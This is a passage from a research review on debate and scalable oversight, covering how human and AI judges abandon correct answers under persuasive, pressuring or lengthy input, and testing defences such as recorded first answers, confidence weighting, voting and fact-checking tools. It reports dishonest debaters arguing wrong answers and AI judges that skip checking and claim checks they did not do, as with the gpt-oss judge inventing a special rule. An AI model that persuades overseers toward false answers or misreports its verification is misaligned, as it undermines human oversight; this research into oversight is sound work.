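These figures do not include unaided accuracy either, but the last column shows the unaided accuracy above which the advice would have hurt radiologists. An inexperienced group that could rate more than 62% of these mammograms correctly alone would have done worse with the advice. If only one suggestion in ten had been wrong, the threshold would have been about 74%, assuming that the radiologists followed right and wrong suggestions as often as before. But they might well have trusted a more reliable system more and caught fewer of its mistakes.

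Similar errors occur outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need.

### Advice that nobody has tampered with

Ordinary AI advice is wrong less often than the advice in the trial with deliberate errors, and its average effect on doctors looks much milder. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians who could use a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points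 higher than the physicians with conventional resources. The physicians in this trial failed to benefit from good advice, whereas those in the trial with deliberate errors followed bad advice.

People with less expertise may benefit more from AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggested diagnoses improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

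A meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, as summarised by Recchia and colleagues). The combination did worse on decisions but better on creating content. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 studies also found no advantage for physicians working with AI over the better of physicians or AI alone.

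Neither finding means that people became less accurate than they were alone. People can gain from a stronger model and still score below it, as those who questioned GPT-3.5 did. In the meta-analysis, people working with an AI system typically scored below it when the system was better than they were. When people were better, the combination usually did better than either alone. That is encouraging for expert judges with a weaker adviser, but scalable oversight is meant for cases where the AI system is stronger.

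### How firm the human evidence is

There is only weak evidence that debate makes people less accurate than they are alone. The clearest sign of harm is the three-point difference that Parrish and colleagues found with rebuttals and a weak incentive to abstain, but the comparison group had the debaters' quotations. An experiment with separate groups would need about 2,400 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both found that people became more accurate after debate. Khan and colleagues also found a benefit in 2024, with judges who could not read the passage.

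These results are still consistent with a small loss among accurate judges. Judges in the two-turn study were 81% accurate without arguments. If judges who started at that level abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates as the 324 people who read debates for Carro and colleagues, their accuracy would fall by about six points. The loss may be smaller if people keep right answers more often on easy questions. Nobody has tested this with human judges who reliably know most of the answers, although they have the most right answers to lose.

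There is much stronger evidence that a single wrong adviser can mislead people, including trained professionals. The effects are large, and the study of 223 health professionals measured them against an unassisted baseline. But these are the effects of wrong advice, and the overall effect also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Even when consultants were wrong half the time, Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues recorded falls in overall accuracy that could have been due to chance.

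## Finding out why the judge changed a right answer

When a judge gives up a right answer after reading a debate or advice, the error looks the same whatever caused it, but different causes need different remedies. A word limit may help a judge who loses track in long text, but it won't help one who gives in whenever somebody disagrees.

Suppose a judge answers the question about the tenant's notice correctly alone, with "yes", and ends with "no" after reading the transcript. There are four likely explanations:

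- **A persuasive wrong argument.** The judge followed the reasoning about the delivery clause and could not see what was wrong with it.
- **Disagreement or pressure.** An AI system that seemed capable answered "no", and the judge gave way without needing a reason.
- **Long or irrelevant text.** After several pages about leases, the judge overlooked the posting clause or mixed up the dates. Pages on any other subject would have had the same effect.
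- **No more checking.** Alone, the judge would have counted the days. With a debater's count to hand, the judge used that instead.

A judge who has stopped checking will also accept weak arguments and unsupported assertions, so this explanation overlaps with the others and needs its own test.

### Five versions of each question

An experimenter can separate most of these causes by giving the judge five versions of each known item, a question the judge reliably gets right alone. The table shows invented results for a model that judged 400 known items, with each version in a separate conversation.

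| What the judge reads with the question | Right out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 396 (99%) |
| 300 words of neutral text | 388 (97%) |
| One sentence asserting the wrong answer, and neutral text | 364 (91%) |
| A 150-word argument for the wrong answer, and neutral text | 316 (79%) |
| The same wrong argument, and a 150-word argument for the right answer | 352 (88%) |

Neutral text brings the total to 300 words when the arguments are shorter, so the last four versions differ in content but not in length.

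Neutral text lowered accuracy by 2 points, which is the effect of having more to read. Asserting the wrong answer lowered it by another 6, the effect of disagreement. Replacing the assertion with an argument lowered it by 12 more, the effect of the reasons. Adding the opposing argument then raised it by 9. The whole debate therefore lowered the judge's accuracy by 11 points, and most of the loss came from the wrong side's reasons. A second judge might score 99%, 98%, 80%, 80% and 88% on the same versions. The debate would lower this judge's accuracy by 11 points too, but disagreement would cause 18 of the 19 points lost before the opposing argument was added, so weakening the wrong side's arguments would not help.

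The 9 points recovered by adding the opposing argument could also have two causes. The argument may have exposed a flaw in the wrong one, or the judge may have only needed some support for the right answer. A sixth version, which pairs the wrong argument with a one-sentence assertion of the right answer, would tell these apart. If the judge scored 87% on it, support alone would account for 8 of the 9 points.

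The versions must otherwise be the same. The judge should see its first answer in all of them or in none, and the prompt should describe the source of the text the same way each time. In the baseline, the judge answers again with nothing new to read, which shows how many answers change anyway.

Detecting a small effect takes many questions. The 2-point fall from neutral text is a net loss of only 8 answers. If 11 answers turned wrong and 3 turned right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The effects may also depend on each other. For example, disagreement might have a larger effect when the judge has just read a long text, so the division into 2, 6 and 12 points holds only for these versions.

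With human judges, each person should see only one version of each question, and the experimenter can rotate the versions so equal numbers of people see each one. People would notice if every argument they read was wrong, so some of their other questions should come with a right argument.

### Testing whether the judge still checks

To find out whether the judge still checks arguments, the experimenter can plant an easily found mistake in the wrong one. In the tenant's case, the argument for "no" might rest on a claim that there are only 58 days between 30 June and 31 August, when there are 62. The argument should depend on the mistake, so that a judge who finds it has no reason left to accept the conclusion.

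Suppose the judge in the table scores 79% when the wrong arguments contain no planted mistakes. If it scores 80% when they do, it is hardly checking the arguments, and it lost the 12 points to reasons because it trusted them. If it scores 96%, it does check, and it was misled by arguments it could not find fault with.

Another test is to warn the judge that the help may be wrong. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), four AI judges looked for faults in texts using an incomplete record. They relied on the record and missed faults that they had caught from the texts alone. When the prompt warned that the record was incomplete or presented it as less authoritative, judges from the Gemini and GPT families caught most or all of these faults again. Claude caught seven of eight again, too few for statistical significance. The fourth judge, the open model Gemma, caught at most 5 of 24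 such faults however the prompt presented the record.

The three judges that recovered could evidently do the checking but hadn't done it before. But their false alarms also rose again, to about the same level as with the texts alone. They seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two case by case. An experimenter who adds a warning should therefore count corrections as well as losses, because a judge that ignores all help will have no losses but will also make no corrections.

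### What counts as neutral text

An argument from another question, with any "yes" or "no" removed, is a better substitute for the real argument than blank space or random words, which a judge never sees in practice. The other question could be whether a different tenant may keep a dog. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used a similar placebo for a judge that looked for errors in answers, replacing the true source with one of the same length from another item.

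Even irrelevant text can push judgements in one direction. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) asked models whether medical cases contained enough information to settle a question. A relevant fact made five models more inclined to think that a case did. Irrelevant text of the same length, only about eight tokens on average, made them less inclined to think so, though step-by-step reasoning reduced this effect. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

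*Reading Is Not Using* (2026), on AI systems for financial research, shows how to deal with this. The researchers used accounting and legal prose like that in real company filings as filler. They first measured how the filler alone shifted the model's judgements, then cancelled that shift by comparing differences between conditions. An experimenter testing debate can run the neutral text on questions where the right answer is "yes" and on questions where it is "no". If accuracy falls on one group and rises on the other, the text is biasing the judge towards one answer.

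### Argument length from 30 to 300 words

The best-known experiment on length in debate does not separate length from persuasion. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One copy of a model explained the right answer in a neutral tone, while another was told to argue for a wrong answer forcefully and emotionally, admitting no doubt. A third copy read both in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The experiment covered five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, each tested at ten word limits from 30 to 300.

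Their main measure is the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts divided by its total confidence in all its verdicts. If a judge is wrong on 3 of 10 questions, with a confidence of 0.8 on those and 0.6 on the other 7, the measure is 2.4/6.6, or 36%. It would be 30% if the judge were equally confident on all 10, so the measure can change even when the verdicts stay the same.

For most of the models, confident errors were least common at limits of 90 to 120 words. Above that range, errors rose again for Mistral 7B, stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B, and crept back up by 300 words for the Llama and Granite models. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers give the judge too little information, while long ones leave more room for rhetoric.

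That is plausible, but both sides' length limits rose together, so a longer transcript also contained more evidence for the truth and more persuasion against it. The experiment didn't test neutral text or a judge answering alone, so it doesn't show whether 300 words of argument made any judge less accurate than answering alone, or whether length was the reason. It does show that shorter arguments aren't always safer, and that the best length for one judge may not suit another.

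A judge may also prefer whichever side wrote more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges for this by padding some answers with filler and cutting others to about 40% of their length. A judge that goes only by length should choose the longer answer in both cases, while one that goes by quality should prefer the full answer to the cut one but not the padded answer to the original. Claude came closest to judging by quality, choosing the full answer over the cut one 96% of the time and slightly disfavouring padding. An experimenter can use the same method in a debate by padding only the wrong side's speeches.

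### Accuracy and the length of the input

Much longer inputs can make models less accurate even when the added text is irrelevant to the question. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted unrelated essays between the information and the question in mathematics, exam and programming problems. They also asked the models to copy out the problem, to check that the models could still find it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

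Adding blank space also caused errors. In one example, a model had to work out x3 from x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and correctly answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it copied all three facts correctly but then concluded that the value of x2 was missing. The effect varied widely between models. On school mathematics, 7,500 spaces lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.0 points and raised Gemini's by 7.7.

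Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length is the cause. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked small open models for the code. With ordinary filler of up to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time. When the filler consisted of similar sentences, some giving other codes for the river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

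That fall is weak evidence about a judge's resistance to false claims, because even an ideal reader could only have guessed which code in the text was true. The result for ordinary filler is more useful, since it shows that a model can find a fact even in a long text.

Liu also offers an explanation for one of the strongest results suggesting that length itself lowers accuracy. Du and colleagues hid the filler from the model but kept the remaining words as far apart as before, and accuracy still fell. When Liu did this in the search for the code, accuracy fell by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, but it didn't fall when the same filler was left visible. Hiding the text seems to create gaps unlike any in the model's training data. Liu therefore recommends using visible neutral text of equal length as the control.

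Neither experiment settles how length affects judging. Liu's task required a model to find a fact, but a judge often has to reason. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell on reasoning tasks even when the filler was ordinary essays. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning. In a small test on exam questions, 4,096 tokens of ordinary text lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

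Most debates are also far shorter than these inputs. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debaters wrote at most 600 words in total, or about 800 tokens. Length alone is therefore unlikely to have caused Claude Sonnet 4's losses, especially as Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that more rounds of debate made no difference. Length is a more likely cause when debaters quote whole contracts or programs.

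Irrelevant text has had only mild effects on AI judges so far. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that completely irrelevant information barely changed the performance of most judges of AI safety. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, placing the true source among two to ten irrelevant documents lowered the judge's recall, the share of errors it caught, by 2 to 5 points. An experimenter should still include neutral text, but a large fall in accuracy after a short debate probably has another cause.

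### Disagreement without a good reason

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, reports the broadest set of rates at which AI judges change their verdicts under pressure. Nine models judged questions such as whether a response was harmful or whether a machine had written a text, and then faced one of four kinds of challenge. The table shows the rates.

| Challenge | Two-way verdict, after one challenge | Two-way verdict, after ten | Five-point rating, after one challenge | Five-point rating, after ten |
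|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Claimed consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |

Without any challenge, changes such as repeating the question or reordering the arguments altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. One counterargument changed the share of two-way verdicts by about 5 percentage points more than one expression of doubt did, but after ten challenges, repeated doubt had changed slightly more verdicts than repeated counterarguments. A false claim that other reviewers disagreed changed the most verdicts in every column. For these judges, then, much of the effect of a challenge did not depend on the reasons it gave.

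Under these four kinds of pressure and a mixture of them, 56% to 63% of the changed verdicts went from right to wrong. As in Dutta and Moharir's experiment, random changes could produce a similar share. Here, that would happen if about 60% of the first verdicts were right.

The researchers had also selected for borderline cases. On an unfiltered sample from one of the safety datasets, mild doubt changed 19.6% of two-way verdicts, compared with 28.0% on the borderline cases, and claimed consensus changed 16.3%, compared with 29.0%. The rates should be lower still on known items, because a judge who answers an item correctly every time is less uncertain about it.

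None of the four challenges was a plain assertion of the opposite answer, which other experiments suggest can be the most effective kind of challenge. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), plainly asserting the wrong answer swayed models that handle both images and text more than appeals to authority or social consensus did, and it succeeded about 52% of the time under repeated pressure. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, a casual assertion was the most persuasive rebuttal, changing 84.5% of all answers, both right and wrong.

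In the five-version test, adding reasons to an assertion might therefore raise accuracy instead of lowering it. If a judge scores 70% after an assertion and 80% after a full wrong argument, the reasons have given it something to check and reject. Kim and Khashabi nevertheless found that when rebuttals gave some or all of the reasoning behind the other answer, the fuller ones persuaded more often, whether or not the reasoning was right. So both the manner of the disagreement and the amount of reasoning matter, and the experimenter should word the assertion in the same tone as the argument.

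In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), as in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models abandoned right answers less readily than wrong ones, and step-by-step reasoning protected right answers more than wrong ones. This suggests that models could have defended some of the right answers they gave up under pressure if they had worked through the problem again.

People respond to more than reasons too, as Liu and colleagues showed when presentation alone moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the altered side.

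### What judges do once a critic has spoken

Elasky and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on whether judges keep checking. In May 2026, they tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In their debates, one copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and may agree or disagree with it. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is right. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

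The problems were 976 programming tasks, with hidden tests that could check the solutions, and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The judges could see the problem and the whole solution. In the table, the gain is the difference in macro-F1 between debate and consultancy. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a right verdict did some checking of their own, such as tracing the program or working out the puzzle's rule.

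| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checking without a critic | Checking with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 (p = 0.23) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 (p = 0.93) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

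Debate helped in three pairings and made no clear difference in two. In those two, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, even though their prompt told them to verify every solution independently.

In one transcript, a short program was supposed to print 1 when its input was 0, but printed 4. The critic pointed out that the program failed on that input, though it misreported the output as 0. The gpt-oss judge responded with a table of checks, in which it falsely claimed that the program had a special rule for an input of 0. It approved the program with 99% confidence.

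The Qwen3.5 35B judge did much better with a critic on a problem about building trees, which are networks of points that branch out from a root. Without a critic, it repeated the examples from the problem statement and approved a faulty program. When the critic argued that the program accepted totals that no tree could have, the judge worked out the smallest possible total itself, tried an example that neither debater had used, and rejected the program.

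### Two conditions for debate to help

Elasky and colleagues concluded that two conditions must hold for debate to help:

1. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution.
2. The judge must treat what the critic writes as a claim to check, not as testimony to summarise.

The critic's advantage over the judge was slightly negative for the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points for the weaker Qwen pairing. The debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so this alone was not enough.

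The first condition is also supported by a test in which Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5 35B judge with the 122B model. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge scored about the same as the old one with debate but much better without it. The second condition has weaker support. It held in the three pairings where the critic had an advantage and failed in the two where the critic had none, so we can't tell from these results whether a judge who stopped checking would fail to benefit from a good critic.

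The gpt-oss judge did not become less accurate when it did less checking. It scored 79.1 with debate and 78.9 when it saw only the solution, probably because it replaced its own checks with those of a critic that was about as good. It would do much worse if the critic became less reliable.

The checking rates are uncertain because Claude Opus labelled the transcripts and no person has confirmed its labels. It labelled between 51 and 89 right verdicts in each format for the code pairings, which is enough to establish a fall from 67% or more to 31% or less. But the rates in the table leave out the wrong verdicts, which matter most for finding the cause of a loss.

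In a separate review of wrong verdicts, when the two weaker judges approved faulty programs, they had nearly always taken shortcuts, such as repeating a debater's claims as if they had checked them. When judges rejected correct solutions, they had usually done some checking but made a mistake in it. In one case, the proposer and critic both correctly described how a program worked, but the Qwen3.5 35B judge invented a bug that an earlier line of the program ruled out. A judge can therefore abandon a right answer because it checked badly, not only because it didn't check, so asking for more checking may not help.

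Instructions to be sceptical and verify everything also affected the size of debate's gain over consultancy. With a simpler prompt without them, the Qwen3.5 35B judge scored 77.4 with consultancy instead of 69.2. Its score with debate hardly changed, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. The gpt-oss judge did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because it more often gave its verdict in an unreadable form.

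### Rebuttals and one-sided defences

The speeches after the critic's opening did not noticeably improve judges' accuracy. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening scored about as well as judges who saw the full debate, and the two sets of verdicts agreed 94% to 99% of the time. For the weakest judge, Qwen3 4B, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, without improving its score.

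Giving the judge more text from the proposer's side did not substitute for a critic. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that solved the same problem independently and defended its own solution. The Qwen3.5 35B judge scored 2.1 points higher, which was not significant (p = 0.24), and Qwen3 4B scored 5.6 points lower (p = 0.003).

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added more than 700 competition mathematics problems for each of three pairings. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage.

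| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

All three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence (consultancy) than when they saw only its solution. Debate therefore appears to improve the gpt-oss judge's score by 6.4 points when compared with consultancy, but it brings no improvement over judging alone. Qwen3 4B scored 5 points lower with a full debate than alone, and the entire drop came after the critic's opening. The authors give no confidence intervals for these differences. From reading the transcripts, they attribute the harm from consultancy to false agreement with the proposer. However, they did not test neutral text of the same length, so they cannot rule out that the extra reading contributed.

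The 2026 follow-up also casts doubt on how much the better judges were checking. Qwen3.5 35B's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. For gpt-oss 20B, the figures were 90.3% and 56.4%. Critics are more often wrong on hard problems, which explains some of the gap. But Qwen3.5 35B, which had the near-perfect checking rate, had the larger gap, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it.

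In all three pairings where debate helped on code and logic, the judge's score with a critic came within 3 points of the critic's own. A judge that copied the critic would produce the same result. Testing the judge with only the critic's verdict, without reasons, would help show whether it is copying. If the judge scored as well with the verdict alone as with the full critique, it would be following the critic's view and making little use of the reasons.

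## Protecting a judge's correct first answer

Always keeping the first answer would protect a judge's correct answers but also stop the judge from fixing wrong ones. A defence is worth using only if the correct answers it saves outnumber the corrections it prevents, which depends on how often the judge is right when answering alone.

If a defence lowers the loss rate by x percentage points and the correction rate by y points, it helps when the judge's unassisted accuracy, p, is high enough:

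p > y/(x + y).

For example, suppose a defence lowers a debate's loss rate from 10% to 4% (x = 6) and its correction rate from 30% to 20% (y = 10). The defence then helps any judge who is right more than 62.5% of the time alone. A judge who is right 80% of the time alone would end at 78% without the defence and 80.8% with it.

A judge with a defence should also be more accurate than the same judge answering alone. If the defence only reduces the harm from a debate, skipping the debate would be better.

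### Writing down the first answer

The easiest defence is to have the judge record an answer and a confidence before reading anything. This may protect some right answers by itself. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, opposing advice changed fewer than half as many of Gemma's answers when the model could see its first answer as when it couldn't. But a judge that keeps right answers because it can see them will also keep wrong ones, and the total number of changes doesn't show which effect is larger.

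The record is more useful if it includes the reason for the answer. In the tenant's notice example, the judge might write "yes, because the lease makes notice effective on posting". If the judge later switches to "no", anyone can check whether the debate gave a reason to disregard the posting clause.

### Asking for a reason before any change

A stricter rule keeps the first answer unless the judge can identify something specific it missed. This should prevent few corrections if changes made without a reason rarely correct anything. *Not One Belief* (2026) supports that for short factual questions. It found that empty challenges made models abandon right answers, while neither challenges nor repeating the question repaired wrong ones. Two-option questions may be different, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. When Yang and colleagues simply repeated yes/no questions,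 Llama 3 70B corrected almost half of its mistakes.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on judges that could investigate for themselves. Each judge had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving 200 customer records into a database. The judge could read a log of the agent's work and, depending on the task, could also run code, query the database or search the web. Automatic checks supplied the true answer.

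The judge first assessed each task three times, and its majority answer counted as its verdict. It then assessed the task three more times after being told in a note that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note therefore gave the correct verdict only when the judge's first verdict was wrong.

Brown and colleagues tried four defences with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The first was a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion. The second was a checklist that made the judge cite an observation for every requirement of the task. The third was advice on verification, drawn from the judge's past runs. The fourth was an audit: a second pass, without tools, overturned any "fail" verdict that cited no specific failure.

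In the table, the last two columns are calculated from the published rates and from Sonnet's unassisted accuracy of 74.7%.

| Defence | Loss rate | Correction rate | Net change per 100 verdicts | Accuracy above which the defence helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −5.9 | |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | −0.7 | 58% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | −7.1 | 85% |
| Learned advice | 8% | 13% | −2.7 | 63% |
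| Audit | 16% | 29% | −4.6 | 33% |

The warning made Sonnet more accurate than it was with the note alone, although it would still have done slightly better if it had never seen the note. Brown and colleagues emphasise that the warning cut the correction rate by 18 points and the loss rate by only 13. However, Sonnet had about three times as many right verdicts as wrong ones, so the warning prevented roughly 10 losses per 100 verdicts and roughly 5 corrections.

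These net changes are uncertain. In the paper's appendix, Sonnet's loss rate without the warning is lower: it lost 78 of 731 right verdicts (11%) and corrected 81 of 247 wrong ones (33%). By those counts, the notes left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 75.1%, and a warning with the same proportional effects would have raised it to about 76%. The warning may also work less well elsewhere, because Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

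The checklist did more harm than good. In 67% of Sonnet's losses, the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then reversed it to agree with the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files, but called some placements "debatable" and marked the requirement unmet. A judge that is ready to defer can usually find something to write on a checklist. Asking judges for step-by-step reasoning didn't help in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiment either.

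Something other than the judge should therefore check the reason. A program could be run on the input that supposedly breaks it. For the lease, the check could be confirming that the clause the judge cites exists and covers when notice takes effect.

A rule that lets a judge change its first answer only when a decisive new check supports the change could block most corrections and still be worthwhile. Across the four judges that Brown and colleagues tested, only about a third of corrections came from such a check. In one, a website had blocked the page the judge needed, and the judge found an archived copy that disproved the agent's claim. In the other two-thirds, the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right or reinterpreted evidence it already had. If the rule worked perfectly, it would prevent nearly all losses and leave a correction rate of about 10%. A judge with Sonnet's starting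 accuracy would then gain about 2.5 points over working alone.

The wording of advice also affects how much a judge defers to it. In a separate test, judges marked which kinds of error an agent had made. When a note asserted that certain errors were present, Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the categories it had previously left blank. When the note asked it to check for the same errors, it marked 22% to 24%. Presenting advice as a list of points to check may therefore reduce deference. The test measured only how much the judge's answers changed, so the effect on corrections is unknown.

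### Combining the first answer with the verdict

An experimenter can also let the judge finish reading and then combine the two answers according to their confidence. Let a be the judge's probability for "yes" when answering alone, and b the probability after the debate. The log-odds of a probability are

L(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)),

which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The combined probability q comes from

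L(q) = w₁L(a) + w₂L(b),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ reflect how far each answer deserves to count.

Suppose the judge in the tenant's case gives "yes" a probability of 90% alone and 20% after the debate. The log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39. If both weights are 1, the sum is 0.81, which is a probability of 69%, so the answer stays "yes". If the judge had been only 70% sure alone, the sum would be −0.54 and the probability 37%, so the answer would change to "no". With equal weights, the rule keeps whichever answer the judge was more confident in.

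Equal weights of 1 are correct only if both probabilities are accurate, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and the two judgements provide independent evidence. The judgements are not independent, because the same knowledge influences both. Judges also tend to be overconfident. If a judge is right only 70% of the time when claiming to be 90% sure, a first answer given with 90% confidence should get a weight of about 0.39. With that weight, the combined probability of "yes" in the tenant's case falls from 69% to 37%, which changes the answer to "no".

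The experimenter should therefore estimate the weights from questions with known answers, using logistic regression, and test them on other questions. Each protocol needs its own weights. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people became much more confident after consultancy but no more accurate, so their confidence after consultancy deserved little weight. Confidence after a debate was more informative. Pooled human judges were right in 61.3% of all verdicts, and in 74.0% of the verdicts they gave with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

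When the judge is a model, the experimenter can ask it the same question several times and use the share of "yes" answers as its probability. Ten "yes" answers out of ten would give infinite log-odds, but adding one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" makes the share 11 out of 12, or 92%. The experimenter should collect the second probability in a separate conversation so that the first answer doesn't count twice.

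How well this works depends on whether confidence separates the losses from the corrections. Suppose a debate causes 10 losses and 6 corrections per 100 questions, and the formula blocks 7 of the losses and 2 of the corrections. That leaves 3 losses and 4 corrections, so a net loss of 4 becomes a net gain of 1. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the formula might block half of each, and the net loss would only shrink to 2.

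### Several judges who vote

A panel can protect right answers if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges has a 10% chance of abandoning a right answer after a debate and a 30% chance of correcting a wrong one. If all three start with the same answer and change their minds independently, the majority will abandon a right answer only 2.8% of the time and correct a wrong one 21.6% of the time. By the test above, voting helps if the judges are right more than about 54% of the time when they answer alone. If the judges are copies that react in the same way, voting changes nothing.

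After the experiment, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three. Members of each group had read the same debate but had not discussed their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

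Most of that 19-point gain came from the debate. About 20% of the 216 people went from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong, which raised individual accuracy by 13 points. Voting then increased the gain, because the accuracy of a three-person majority is further from 50% than the accuracy of its members. If independent judges improved from 45% to 58%, their majorities would improve from 42.5% to 61.9%, almost exactly what Carro and colleagues found.

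The same arithmetic means that voting makes a group less accurate when most of its members are wrong. It also means that the baseline for a panel that debates should be a panel that votes without debating. Three independent judges who are each right 85% of the time would reach about 94% by majority vote.

Voting did little to improve the accuracy of model judges. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5% to 53.8% after a debate, a change that could be due to chance. Accuracy started near 50% because these judges were assigned beliefs, some of them false.

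Making the copies agree lowered their accuracy. After a debate, the majority was right in 49.0% of panels. The copies then discussed the question for three rounds and had to reach a consensus, which was right in 44.0% (p = 0.022). In panels where most members had a true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. If half the panels were of this kind, accuracy in the others rose only from about 5% to 6%, so the discussion lost many correct answers and corrected hardly any wrong ones.

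The table shows why by comparing how often judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion when they had been right and when they had been wrong.

| Panel | Right minority judges who changed | Wrong minority judges who changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

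Judges who were right changed their answers more often than judges who were wrong when all were copies of one model, but less often in panels that mixed different models. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the different models may not be the only cause of these results. The assigned beliefs again make changes of answer hard to interpret.

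Group discussion didn't make people more accurate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Larger panels didn't significantly improve accuracy for models either. The evidence therefore favours using a few judges who vote separately, and using different models if the judges are AI systems.

### A tool for checking facts

Giving a judge a way to check the debaters' claims can backfire, as an experiment from April 2026 shows. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented worlds, with three debates per question. The debaters could read a description of the world. The judge couldn't, but it could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a given claim, and the copy could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

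The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, over 318 debates for each judge except in the last column, which covers only 39.

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

With two queries, the larger judge's wrong verdicts rose from 6 to 30, so at least 24 correct verdicts became wrong. The 8B judge started with more wrong verdicts and also did worst with two queries.

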